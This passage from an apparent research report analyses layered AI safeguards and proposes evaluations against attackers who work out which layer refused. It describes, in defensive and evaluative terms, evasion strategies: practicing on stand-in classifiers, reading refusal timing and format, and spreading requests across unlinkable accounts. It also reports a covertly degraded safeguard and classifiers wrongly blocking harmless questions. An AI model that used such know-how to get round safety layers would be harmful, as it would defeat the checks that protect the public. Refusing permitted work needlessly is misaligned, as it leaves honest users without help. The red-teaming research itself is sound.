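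The analysis also covered the agent's behavior, not which layer had refused. Other red-teaming programs from 2026 have the same limitation. *JailbreakSkill* (2026) has a model sort failures into refusals, rewritten requests that no longer ask for the harmful content, and requests with too little context. These categories are useful because a request that has lost its original meaning needs a different remedy from one the system refused. But a refusal by the target model and a block by a classifier would both count as refusals.

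*ASPIRE* (2026) requires more evidence. For every case, its evaluating model must identify where the attack stalled or succeeded and support this with exact quotations from the record. This makes it harder to invent events, but a model can quote a record accurately and still give the wrong reason for an attack's failure.

None of these studies measures whether an attacker correctly identifies the layer that refused. Researchers with their own stack could measure this fairly easily by asking the attacker to name the responsible layer after each refusal and comparing its answers with the system's logs. They could also occasionally give the attacker a false label for that layer. The false label should change what the attacker tries next if it uses its beliefs about the layers, but not if it only follows a score.

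## Limiting what refusals reveal, and what it costs

Developers can make localization harder by revealing less in each refusal. They can also limit how many refusals anyone gets, which slows every kind of search. Both approaches have drawbacks for honest users.

### Making refusals look alike

The most direct countermeasure is to send the same kind of refusal whichever layer blocked the request. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that the model could write the refusal even when a classifier blocks the request. An attacker would then know that the request had failed, but not whether a classifier or the model had stopped it.

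Timing can reveal which layer refused a request even when the wording doesn't. An input classifier can block a request before the model has written anything, so its refusals tend to arrive sooner. McKenzie and colleagues therefore recommend running a flagged request through the remaining layers anyway.

They didn't test either measure. In *Layered AI Defenses Have Holes*, a shorter summary of the work, McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2025) say that knowing which layer blocked a request was critical to their 71% success rate. That is plausible for an attack that works through the layers in order. But an attacker without that information can run extra tests instead, and in the theory section's example this still took far fewer requests than brute force. Hackett and Garraghan's method used format, wording and timing to tell refusals apart, so making refusals match in only one of these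 ways probably wouldn't be enough.

Running every layer adds little computation on ordinary traffic. If the input classifier blocks 1% of requests, the model has to answer about 1% more requests, and nobody sees the extra answers. An automated attacker would raise this figure, since the provider would generate an answer to every refused request.

The delay is a bigger drawback. Chatbots usually show an answer as they write it, and an answer that stops halfway is an obvious sign that an output check fired. To hide this, the provider has to hold back the whole answer until the last check has finished. At 50 tokens a second, someone waiting for a 1,000-token answer would look at a blank screen for 20 seconds. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes the same dilemma, in which a safeguard that reads the answer must either delay the first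 words or release text it can't take back.

OpenAI sometimes delays answers in this way, but only for users who may be violating its policies, so other users don't have to wait. However, a user may infer from the delay that they have attracted attention.

### Keeping the classifiers private

Uniform refusals don't stop attackers from practicing on a stand-in. To make stand-ins less useful, McKenzie and colleagues recommend against releasing production classifiers, or closely related ones, as open-weight models or separate moderation services. Developers can also train classifiers on private data or build them from unreleased models.

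Yang, Wu and colleagues were able to identify open-weight guardrails, which supports the first recommendation. There is weaker evidence that a guardrail is harder to attack just because it differs from the attacker's stand-in. McKenzie and colleagues' stand-in used a different model from the target and much simpler instructions, and the attack still worked a third of the time.

Secrecy also makes outside research harder. McKenzie and colleagues could build and attack their own stack only because other developers had released suitable models. A large company could publish one classifier and use another in production, but outsiders would then not be studying the system that protects the public.

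### What a blocked request returns

In 2025, Claude Opus 4's refusals to software customers named the layer that refused. Anthropic's refusals to these customers no longer do so, but they usually give a policy area. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, Google's *Safety settings* and Microsoft's Azure documentation describe what those companies' software returns.

| Provider | What the customer's software receives | What this reveals about the layer |
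|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A refusal marker, usually with a policy area and a short explanation | A classifier acted, either before the answer began or partway through it |
| OpenAI (cybersecurity) | One error code for suspicious activity | A check outside the model acted, or the account has lost access |
| Google | An error code and a message | One code covers both inputs and answers, but three others mean that a filter blocked the input |
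| Microsoft | An error giving the category of harm | Some categories apply only to prompts and others only to answers |

All four formats help an attacker tell a filter's block from the model's own refusal, because the model declines in ordinary prose. The attacker doesn't need a clever method for that part of localization. Telling an input block from an output block is harder in some cases, but none of the four providers consistently hides the difference.

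Google has moved some way toward uniform refusals. An older version of its interface reported blocked prompts and blocked answers in separate fields, according to Google's documentation. But developers using its AI Studio website can still see the category of a block and the estimated probability of harm. A program that follows a score could use even a rough probability. The adjustable filters behind these ratings are off by default for recent Gemini models, so they probably aren't Google's main protection against the most dangerous requests. Google doesn't let developers adjust its built-in protections against core harms, such as content that endangers children.

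Claude Opus 5.5 now passes some flagged requests to a weaker model, as Fable 5 does. Anthropic shows app users a notice and labels the answer with the name of the model that wrote it. According to *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (2026), an independent guide, OpenAI's coding tool Codex had a similar arrangement in April 2026, sending suspicious cybersecurity requests to GPT-5.2 and telling the user.

Such a notice also reveals that the model didn't refuse by itself, because only a classifier can trigger Anthropic's automatic switch. Telling users this directly conflicts with McKenzie and colleagues' advice to make all refusals look the same.

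### A safeguard that users couldn't see

At launch, Fable 5 also had a safeguard that revealed almost nothing. When it detected requests about advanced AI development, such as building infrastructure to train large models, it made the answers less effective without telling the user. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*).

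This hides far more from attackers than a uniform refusal does, because someone who gets a mediocre answer can't tell whether a layer intervened or the model misunderstood or isn't very good at the task. Honest researchers can't tell either. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called it "appalling" to lose access to leading models in an underhand way, and some safety experts who usually agree with Anthropic also objected.

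Anthropic reversed the policy the day after launch and apologized. It told Fortune that flagged requests would visibly fall back to Claude Opus 4.8 and that software customers would get a reason (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*).

Anthropic's explanation is one of the few public statements of what a developer hoped to gain by hiding a safeguard. "Visible safeguards can be probed, so they have to be robust," the company wrote in a post that appears in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026). It said that making them robust takes time, while invisible safeguards could be narrower and cause very few false positives. Anthropic also told Goldman that users might see more false positives as it refined the classifiers.

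A visible safeguard blocks more innocent requests, probably because attackers who can see when a classifier fires can find its boundary, so the developer needs to leave a wider margin around the harmful requests. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes such a margin, containing requests that are very likely harmless but that the classifier blocks as a precaution. The company gave no figures for how much wider the visible AI development safeguard had to be, so outsiders can't judge whether the secrecy had much benefit.

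### What honest users lose

When a request is blocked by mistake, honest users change something and try again, much as attackers do. OpenAI's help page for ChatGPT users, *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests*, suggests narrowing the request and leaving out unnecessary technical detail. Anthropic says that editing the previous message often helps. It would be hard to write advice for honest users that didn't also help attackers.

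The safeguards can mistakenly block plainly harmless questions. Soon after Fable 5 launched, a writer asked it "What is protein?" and the system fell back to a weaker model, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. The same question later got a normal answer. According to Anthropic's early figures, cited in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, more than 95% of sessions had no fallback, so up to one session in 20 may have had at least one.

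Knowing which subject triggered a refusal is probably more useful to these users than knowing which layer did. A nurse who learns that a biology check fired can rephrase the question or ask another model. A vague message is much less helpful. In August 2025, a developer complained in a forum post, *Why are simple prompts flagged as violating policy?*, about an error message with a warning that a prompt might violate OpenAI's usage policy and a suggestion to try a different one. The message didn't identify which part of the policy was at issue.

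Refusal notices that name the policy area but not the layer that blocked the request seem like a reasonable compromise, because attackers already know what they asked for and learn relatively little from the area. More detail is riskier, since Man and colleagues' attacker did better when the guardrail explained its refusals. But the policy area alone doesn't always let an honest user fix the problem. If a user attaches ten documents and the notice mentions only biology, they can't tell which document triggered the classifier.

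Developers who build products on these models need refusals that their software can recognize. Anthropic returns refusals as normal responses instead of errors, and warns that ordinary error monitoring will miss them. Each refusal carries a marker, which Anthropic's software uses to retry the request on another model. Without the marker, customers' programs would have to infer from the wording which answers were refusals, as Pfister and colleagues did in their password game.

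Suppose a company's research assistant fails on one run in 50, and the developer learns only that a filter stopped it. The cause could be a web page the assistant read or a sentence it wrote, and the developer may have to rerun the task many times to find out which. The developer would fix a problem with a web page by changing the assistant's sources, and a problem with its writing by changing its instructions.

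Outside testers need even more information. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes tests by the company Vals AI on graduate-level science questions. Fable 5 scored 93.18% when Claude Opus 4.8 answered the questions it refused, and 55.56% when refusals counted as failures, so the older model must have correctly answered about 38% of the questions. If the switch had been invisible, the testers would have credited Fable 5 with those answers. Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's testing software, records which model produced each answer, according to the institute's *Fallbacks*.

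Providers could reserve detailed refusals for people they have vetted. Anthropic and OpenAI already relax some restrictions for approved security and biology organizations, and OpenAI gave its four outside red-teaming firms feedback from different stages of the stack. This policy would help established laboratories more than independent researchers, who may find it harder to get approval.

### Limits, charges and bans

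A limit on refused requests can work even if every refusal is fully labeled, as Pfister and colleagues' simulation of a three-block limit suggested.

Real providers seem to be more lenient. If a customer's requests to GPT-5 repeatedly reach a high risk level, OpenAI returns an error and sends a warning email. If the requests continue, usually for more than seven days, it cuts off the customer's access. A company that builds a product on the model can send OpenAI a stable identifier for each of its users, so OpenAI can block one person instead of the whole company. Without identifiers, one person's suspicious cybersecurity requests can temporarily shut down the product for everyone. But OpenAI says it can't currently unblock an identifier after a high-confidence policy violation.

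Anthropic also charges for some refusals. Blocked requests count against a customer's rate limit, and since at least September 2026 the company has billed for requests blocked before any output if they fall under biology, AI development or attempts to extract the model's reasoning. Anthropic says it does this to disrupt large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards. It chose these categories because they have few false positives. Cybersecurity isn't among them, so people doing legitimate security work don't pay for requests blocked before any output.

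The charge for refused requests is unlikely to deter a well-funded attacker. At an assumed $10 per million input tokens, a refused 400-token request would cost 0.4 cents. The UK AI Security Institute needed 660,000 queries against Anthropic's system. An automated search of that size would cost about $2,600 even if every query were refused and billed, far less than Anthropic's top bounty for a successful attack. Longer requests would cost more, but the risk of losing the account is probably a stronger deterrent.

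Closing accounts also shuts out innocent people. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) lists 11.4 million bans for the first half of 2026, nearly eight times the 1.45 million that Anthropic reported for the previous six months. Users filed 398,000 appeals, and the company overturned 42,000 bans, equal to about 11% of appeals but only 0.4% of bans.

The true share of wrongful bans could be higher than 0.4%, because most banned users never appealed. If unappealed bans were wrong as often as appealed ones, about 1.2 million accounts would have been closed by mistake. That is almost certainly an overestimate, since people who knowingly broke the rules have less reason to appeal. These figures also cover bans for any reason, including opening an account from a country Anthropic doesn't support, so they don't show how many people lost an account for repeatedly triggering a classifier.

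### Requests spread over many accounts

The case for traffic-level monitoring is clearest when attackers split a harmful task into innocent-looking questions. In *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025), safeguards that judged each prompt alone had difficulty detecting such an attack, while monitors that tracked all of a user's queries showed promise.

Such monitors have to identify which requests belong together. Sun and colleagues studied an attacker who sends the parts of a task through accounts that the provider can't link and combines the answers elsewhere. They built 91 tasks and collected 11,393 harmless requests for the same kinds of help. They tested ten monitoring policies, requiring each to block no more than 1% of these harmless requests and 0.5% of unrelated traffic. Every policy either failed to stop the attacks or blocked too many honest users.

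A monitor can treat new accounts with more suspicion if most honest users have long-standing accounts. But if many honest users are new too, the attacker's requests look just like theirs, and a monitor allowed to block only 1% of honest requests will block only about 1% of the attacker's. The tasks needed four pieces of help on average. At that block rate, an attacker with one try at each piece would fail about 4% of the time, and one who could retry each piece once would fail about 0.04%.

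Sun and colleagues also found that an attacker who kept a fixed approach succeeded 47.2% of the time, while one who learned from whether the system allowed or blocked each request succeeded 99.4% of the time. Even if every refusal is identical, an attacker can still see whether a request was blocked. However, each request in the study was acceptable by itself, so the result doesn't show how easily people could get past a stack of classifiers.

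Proposed remedies include linking identities more reliably and making new ones difficult to obtain. Both would make anonymous use harder. Monitoring over time also requires the provider to keep records. Anthropic retains data from Claude Fable 5 for 30 days and doesn't offer the model to customers who want nothing stored. OpenAI lets some customers opt out of storage but applies extra blocks to their individual requests, perhaps because it can't look back at their history.

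### The obscurity objection

Hiding which layer refused can look like security through obscurity, or protection that depends on attackers not knowing how a system works. The cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs gave the classic argument against this in 1883, writing that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy captures the system. Only the key should need to be secret, because a key is easy to replace. A layered AI defense has no real equivalent of a key, so once attackers learn to tell its layers apart, the developer can't fix that with a simple replacement, and the layers are no stronger than before.

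Kerckhoffs was writing about designs, however, and a developer can publish a stack's design while withholding the result of each check, as cryptographers do. In 1998, Daniel Bleichenbacher showed that attackers could decrypt some protected internet traffic if a server's error messages revealed which messages had the wrong format. The usual fix was to have the server continue as if the format were correct, so that every failure looked the same. This closely resembles running every layer after one has flagged a request. Similarly, returning the same message for every failed Wi-Fi PIN would have slowed the search enormously, even for an attacker who knew exactly how the system worked.

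But in both cases the uniform message protected a particular secret that was hard to guess. An attacker facing an AI system can succeed with any request that passes every layer, and there may be a great many such requests. Denying feedback slows the search for one, and how much depends on how well the attacker can manage without labels.

That extra effort is useful against people with one account and limited patience. It does much less against an attacker who practices on a stand-in, where every layer's verdict is visible, and then sends only a few requests to the real system. Limits on refusals also do much less if an attacker can open new accounts faster than the provider can link them. Well-funded groups are the most likely to do either, so these measures are weakest against some of the attackers that developers worry about most.

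Secrecy can also make a developer too comfortable with a weak layer. Anthropic says it hid Fable 5's safeguard on AI development partly because a visible one would have taken longer to make robust. For that layer, at least, secrecy substituted for robustness, which is what Kerckhoffs warned against.

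## How to evaluate layered defenses against attackers who diagnose

A developer can only find out whether a defense is robust or just hard to observe by testing it with attackers who can see more than the public can. Nobody has settled how to do this. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* says that evaluations largely cover model-level safeguards and leave out other parts of the stack, such as access controls. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, doesn't recommend any combination of safeguards in its *Preliminary Taxonomy of AI Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025), because measuring how well they resist new attacks is still an active research area.

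### What current guidance asks for

The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* sets out five steps. Developers state what their safeguards must achieve, list the safeguards, gather evidence that they work, plan regular retests, and decide whether all this is enough. They should also say which attackers they have in mind and what they are assuming. Red-teaming counts as evidence whether it covers all the safeguards together or only individual components. It seems developers could therefore test every layer alone and never test the whole stack.

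*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) is much more specific. Written with the institute, it sets out the argument a hypothetical developer might use to show that the risk of misuse is below some threshold. The attackers it considers are novices with little relevant experience and less than $30,000. The red team must know at least as much about the safeguards as these novices will. For example, if the developer plans to publish a description of its safeguards, the testers need it too. They can also search the internet for jailbreaks and buy them.

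Under this rule, a refusal in the test has to reveal at least as much as a refusal in the product. Anthropic's software shows customers when a classifier has acted, so a test that omitted this information could make the defense look stronger than it is.

Clymer and colleagues test refusal training and classifiers together but account bans separately. In the main test, testers keep their accounts but learn when the system would have banned them. A second team measures how long it takes to get around a ban, and the developer adds that time to the testers' score for each ban. If a tester works for 12 hours and triggers six bans that each take five hours to get around, the total is 42 hours. One practical reason to test bans separately, according to the AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, is that testing everything at once is often difficult. Testers who kept losing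 their accounts would also spend less time looking for jailbreaks.

Adding up times is reasonable for bans, since replacing an account probably takes about the same time no matter what the tester wrote. Combining separate scores for two classifiers is much riskier, because only the attacks that the first one misses reach the second.

The main test measures *E*(*r*), the time it takes to evade the safeguards on *r* harmful requests, for different values of *r*. An attacker who makes *Q* requests a day needs *r*/*Q* days without safeguards and *r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*) days with them. Suppose a project needs 100 requests and the attacker makes five a day, so it takes 20 days without safeguards. If evasion adds half a day to each request, the project takes 70 days. If the attacker instead spends 10 days finding a method that works on every request, it takes 30 days. Testers therefore need enough time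 and enough requests to reuse what they learn. A test that gives each person one request and an afternoon can't distinguish these two cases.

OWASP, a software security nonprofit, published its *GenAI Red Teaming Manual Version 1.0* (2026) in October. The manual divides testing into eight phases, from planning and reconnaissance to reporting and remediation. NeuralTrust (2026), a security company that contributed to the manual, describes a July draft in which testers diagnose the target's defenses before attacking. They gather information about the defenses, for instance by inferring which family of models the target uses from how it refuses, and then map its guardrails. The draft's measures include the attack success rate, the false-positive rate and pass@k, which is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. A developer can calculate all of these for a whole system without learning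 which layer stopped the attacks.

Clymer and colleagues set a minimum for what testers know but don't vary it, so their method can't show how much that knowledge helps an attacker.

### Why separate scores mislead

Suppose a developer runs the same 1,000 attacks against two layers separately. Each layer blocks 900, but the second blocks only 40 of the 100 attacks that the first missed. The other 60 get past both layers, which is 6% of all attacks rather than the 1% suggested by multiplying the two miss rates.

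The 40% is a conditional block rate, meaning the share of attacks a layer blocks among those that got past every earlier layer. If *m*₁ is the first layer's miss rate, *m*₂ the second layer's miss rate on what the first let through, and so on, then

share of attacks that get through = *m*₁ × *m*₂ × … × *m*ₙ.

For a fixed set of attacks this is exact, however correlated the layers' failures are. Here it gives 0.1 × 0.6, or 6%.

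The second layer's score of 90% is nearly irrelevant to how well the stack performs, because 860 of the 900 attacks it blocked would have failed against the first layer anyway. As with Littlewood and Strigini's intrusion detectors, a layer with a lower score could complement the first layer better. If it blocked only 70% of all attacks but 80 of the 100 that the first layer missed, the share of attacks that get through both layers would fall to 2%.

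Diagnosis makes the error more serious. If an attacker learns to get past the first layer every time, and their attacks resemble the 100 that it missed, about 60% will succeed, up from 6%. The developer who assumed independence would have expected 10%.

Measuring conditional rates takes many attacks, because few reach the later layers. If the second layer blocks 40 of the 100 attacks that reach it, the 95% confidence interval for its block rate runs from about 31% to 50%. If the developer had started with 100 attacks instead of 1,000, only 10 would have reached the second layer. Blocking 4 of those 10 would give an interval from 17% to 69%, too wide to be much use. One remedy is to let testers attack the first layer alone until they have several hundred attacks that get past it, check that these still ask for something harmful, and then run them through the second layer.

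### Three groups with the same budget

A developer could measure how much attackers benefit from information about the layers by randomly assigning testers to three groups that attack the same stack.

| Arm | What testers can learn |
|---|---|
| Unlabeled refusals | Only that the stack refused |
| Truthful labels | Which layer refused |
| Separate access | The verdict of any single layer on any text they send it |

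These match McKenzie and colleagues' levels of access for an attacker who can't see the classifiers' scores. In every arm, an attack counts as successful only if a single request gets a harmful answer through the whole stack.

Everything else should be the same, including the time limit, the harmful requests and any computing power. A query to one layer should count as an attempt, just as a query to the whole stack does. Without these rules, unequal effort could distort the result, as it did in McKenzie and colleagues' comparison. The instructions should also be as similar as possible, since Feffer and colleagues found that wording alone can shift an automated attacker's success rate by several points.

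The unlabeled refusals must not reveal which layer produced them. To check this before the experiment, the developer can train a program to guess the layer from the wording, format and timing of refusals. If the program does better than chance, testers in the first arm could also learn to identify the layer. The developer also has to keep the safeguards unchanged during the experiment and prevent testers from sharing tips, because one good tip passed between arms could erase the difference between them.

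Testers in different arms will probably trigger different numbers of refusals, so enforcing bans would leave some with less time to search. The developer can instead record bans without enforcing them, as Clymer and colleagues suggest, and later calculate how many accounts each successful attack would have used.

### An invented result

Suppose 360 people take part, 120 in each arm, and each has 20 hours and 200 attempts.

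| Arm | Testers who succeeded | Success rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlabeled refusals | 18 of 120 | 15% | 10% to 22% |
| Truthful labels | 36 of 120 | 30% | 22% to 39% |
| Separate access | 42 of 120 | 35% | 27% to 44% |

Labels showing which layer refused doubled the testers' success rate, an increase of 15 percentage points with a confidence interval from about 5 to 25. The labels almost certainly helped, but the benefit could be fairly small. Because the testers were assigned at random, differences in patience or experience are unlikely to explain the result.

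Separate access added another 5 points, with an interval from −7 to 17. That interval includes both no benefit and a large one, so the result doesn't show that separate access is ineffective. An experiment would need about 1,400 testers per arm to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 5 points, which is hardly practical with people. About 120 per arm is enough for the 15-point difference.

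If separate access turns out to help, it is probably because it avoids masking, so testers can start on the output classifier immediately.

Sixty-five percent of the testers with separate access still failed, and evaluators can use the logs to find out why. Suppose 90 of the 120 testers got past every layer individually. Only 42 succeeded against the whole stack, so the other 48 had a solution for each layer but never combined them into one request. That would suggest that combining the solutions was the main obstacle, although some of the 48 may have run out of time.

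If labels had made no difference, the reason could be that knowing which layer refused doesn't help, or that testers without labels could already tell. Success rates alone can't separate these explanations, so the developer also needs to measure how often testers correctly identify which layer refused.

Automated attackers make large samples easy to collect, but the number of runs can overstate how precise the results are. If a program makes 20 runs at each of 60 requests, the 1,200 results aren't independent, because some requests are much harder than others. With a correlation of 0.3 between runs at the same request, the 1,200 runs estimate the success rate about as precisely as 180 independent runs would. Using the same requests in every arm and comparing the arms request by request recovers much of the lost precision.

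### Scoring guesses about the last refusal

The simplest way to measure localization is to have testers name the layer that blocked their last attempt before they make the next one, and compare their answers with the system's logs. Asking then avoids hindsight bias.

This question is useful only when refusals have no labels. Testers who have labels can instead name the part of the request they think triggered the layer. The developer can check their answer by removing that part and sending the rest to a copy of the layer several times.

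Raw accuracy can be a misleading measure of how well a tester identifies which layer caused a refusal. Suppose that of 200 refusals, 140 come from the input classifier, 40 from the model and 20 from the output classifier. A tester who always blames the input classifier is right 70% of the time without diagnosing anything. Another tester correctly identifies 98 of the 140, 28 of the 40 and 14 of the 20, and is also right 70% of the time. Calculating accuracy for each layer and averaging the three results separates the two testers. The first scores 33%, the same as guessing, and the second scores 70%.

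It's better still to ask testers how probable it is that each layer was responsible, because a tester who is 90% sure of the wrong layer will probably waste more attempts than one who only slightly suspects it. The Brier score penalizes confident mistakes heavily. It adds up the squared differences between the stated probabilities and what happened, so lower is better. A tester who gives the input classifier 80% and the other two layers 10% each scores 0.06 if the input classifier was responsible and 1.46 if the output classifier was. Giving each layer a third always scores 0.67.

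Asking testers to name a layer after every refusal may change what the question measures, because they may start thinking about layers when they otherwise wouldn't have. The developer can estimate this effect by asking only a random half of the testers in each arm and checking whether that half succeeds more often than the other.

An automated attacker can answer the same question in a fixed format, but a language model may name the right layer and then not use that answer. False labels can test for this, as the discussion of automated search suggested. Another test is to give the model's diagnosis to a second attacker that has seen the failed request but not the rest of the session. If the second attacker does better with real diagnoses than with diagnoses shuffled between sessions, the real ones contain information an attacker can use, but this doesn't prove that the first model used it.

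### Does accuracy lead to success?

Even if testers who correctly name the layer that blocked them succeed more often, their accuracy may not be the reason. Suppose 100 testers are good at naming the layer and 100 are bad at it, and that 80 of the good ones know the subject of the harmful requests well, compared with 20 of the bad ones. If 45% of testers who know the subject succeed and 10% of the rest do, however well they name the layer, the accurate group will succeed 38% of the time and the inaccurate group 17%. Comparing testers with similar subject knowledge, measured by a quiz before the test, would make this gap disappear.

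Adjusting for the number of attempts or the time spent can distort the comparison, because successful testers usually stop, which makes session length partly a result of success. It is cleaner to measure each tester's accuracy over their first 30 refusals and then see who succeeds in the next 100 attempts and 10 hours. Anyone who succeeds before the 30th refusal is excluded, so the results describe only the harder part of the search.

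Using the same model for every automated attacker keeps subject knowledge fixed. Harmful requests still vary in difficulty, so evaluators should compare runs on the same request.

The random assignment of labels provides a check on the comparison between individual testers. Suppose testers without labels name the right layer 60% of the time, and labels raise this to 100%. In the invented result, success rose by 15 points, or nearly 4 points for every 10 points of accuracy. This calculation assumes that labels help only by making testers more accurate, which isn't quite true, because labels also save the attempts testers would have used to identify the layer. If the comparison between individual testers suggests a much larger effect, the accurate testers were probably better in other ways too.

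### How often attackers repeat refuted ideas

A tester can identify the right layer every time and still keep trying ideas that have already failed. In Vessey's study of programmers, the printout had already ruled out nearly half of the stated guesses. Automated attackers may have a similar weakness. OWASP's *LLM Exploit Generation Guide 2.0* (2026) reports that autonomous agents attacking live cybersecurity targets were often noisy and repetitive, while attacks guided by people could be quieter.

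The repetition rate is the share of attempts that depend on an idea the tester's own earlier results have refuted. Suppose a tester believes that a certain word triggers the input classifier. If a message containing the word has already got through, and the classifier always treats the word the same way, that result refutes the belief. Every later attempt that only removes the word counts as a repeat.

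Ideas about wording are harder to refute because chatbots' answers vary. If a good wording gets past a layer 30% of the time, it will still fail eight times in a row almost 6% of the time, and nine times in a row about 4% of the time. A developer who wants to be 95% sure should therefore count the wording as refuted only after nine failures in a row. Counting it as refuted after one failure would penalize testers for sensibly trying again.

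Someone has to decide which attempts depend on the same idea. Two people could do this for a sample of sessions without knowing which arm each session came from, and the developer could then check how well they agree. A language model could label the remaining sessions.

The repetition rate also helps interpret the budget. If 120 of an attacker's 200 attempts repeat refuted ideas, the defense has faced only about 80 useful attempts.

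### What a report should disclose

A success rate means little unless the reader knows how it was measured. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) notes that red-teaming has traditionally been a way to learn about weaknesses, but that people increasingly use it to produce numbers. *Why Attack Success Rate (ASR) Isn't Comparable Across Jailbreak Papers*, by the testing software company Promptfoo, identifies three choices that determine what such a number represents: how many attempts the attacker had, which requests the test used, and what judged the answers. The number of attempts alone can make a defense that seemed strong look weak, because a low success rate per attempt can add up to a high one over many attempts.

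The judge's accuracy matters most when a defense is strong. *When Scanners Lie* (Erez, Hofman and colleagues, 2026) examines unstable judgments in the automated tools that scan AI systems for weaknesses. If 10 of 1,000 attacks succeed, and the judge catches all 10 but wrongly flags 2% of the failures, it will report about 30 successes, two thirds of them false. Reports should therefore include the judge's error rate, measured on answers that people have checked. The rate should be given separately for each arm, because attackers with labels may produce more disguised answers, which are harder to grade.

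For a layered defense, a report also needs to include:

- which layers were running, in what order, and whether anything changed during the test
- what testers knew beforehand, and what each refusal revealed through its wording, format and timing
- the attempts, hours, accounts and computing power used by everyone, including people who failed
- each layer's conditional block rate, with the number of attacks behind it
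- how often testers named the right layer, and how often they repeated refuted ideas
- how many harmless requests the same settings blocked

GovAI recommends a separate report for each major deployment configuration instead of one per model, since a company may offer the same model with different safeguards to different customers. It also wants to know how well a model performs once someone has bypassed its safeguards. This matters because an attack that gets past the safeguards can also make the model less capable, as Anthropic's tests showed.

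Some of these details would help attackers. The AI Security Institute accepts that developers won't share every detail with everyone, and suggests they give relevant third parties the full justification and publish a version that may be redacted. An outside evaluator needs conditional block rates, for example, but publishing them would show attackers which layer to work on first.

### When to stop testing

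Developers should decide how long to test before they start, so that they aren't tempted to stop when the results look good. If they compare two arms after each fifth of the data and stop as soon as the difference is significant at the 5% level, they will find a difference about 14% of the time when none exists. They can still look early if they use a threshold stricter than 5% at each look.

How long red-teaming must run depends on the jailbreak rate the developer wants to rule out. To be 95% confident that testers find fewer than one universal jailbreak per 1,000 hours, the developer needs about 3,000 hours of testing without one. Lowering the target to one per 10,000 hours raises that to 30,000 hours, which few companies would pay for.

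These figures assume that testers are no more likely to succeed in the last hour than in the first. Testers who diagnose should improve, and in Anthropic's week-long public test every complete success came in the last two days. So the developer should also track progress against individual layers. If testers got past the input classifier on 2% of attempts in the first week and 15% in the last, they are still improving, and an absence of complete successes is weak evidence that the defenses will hold. If the rate has been flat for weeks, more of the same testing probably won't reveal much, and bringing in different people may be better.

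An early jailbreak may be enough to show that the defense isn't ready, but comparing the arms still requires the planned number of testers.

Clymer and colleagues want testing to continue after release for as long as the model is available, perhaps through a bounty program. In their example, the developer has a month to respond when the estimated risk approaches the threshold. In a simulation with illustrative settings, the risk crossed the threshold three months after a universal jailbreak appeared, so a month was fast enough. They warn that this approach suits projects that take an attacker weeks or months and is hard to apply to harms that need only a few requests.

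Changing one layer is also a reason to retest the others. If the developer retrains only the input classifier, different attacks will reach the output classifier, and its conditional block rate can change.

### Do labels exaggerate the risk?

One objection to the arm with labels is that it overstates the danger if a product's refusals all look the same, because real attackers would have to work out which layer refused. Wang, Knight and colleagues (2025), in *A Red Teaming Roadmap Towards System-Level Safety*, argue that red-teaming should use realistic threat models. Clymer and colleagues also warn that overly conservative evaluations risk "crying wolf". A developer who fails an unrealistically hard test might make the classifiers stricter, which would mistakenly refuse more honest users.

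The objection doesn't apply to many products, because their refusals already reveal something about which layer produced them. Where refusals do look alike, testing with labels still measures the worst case, in which the attacker always identifies the layer correctly. This is useful because a developer can't know how well attackers will learn to tell the layers apart over the next year.

Suppose the developer will accept a success rate of up to 25% in the invented experiment. The unlabeled arm passes, since even the top of its interval is 22%, while the labeled arm fails at 30%. The defense is then acceptable only as long as attackers can't reliably tell which layer refused. The developer can release the model but should keep testing whether outsiders can identify the layers, and should treat a program that can identify them as a serious finding even if it hasn't produced any harmful answers.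 If both arms had passed, the developer could label refusals to help honest users without much worry.

The worst case accounts only for attackers knowing which layer refused. Attackers with 200 hours instead of 20, or with a good stand-in for the whole stack, could easily do better than the 30% in the labeled arm.
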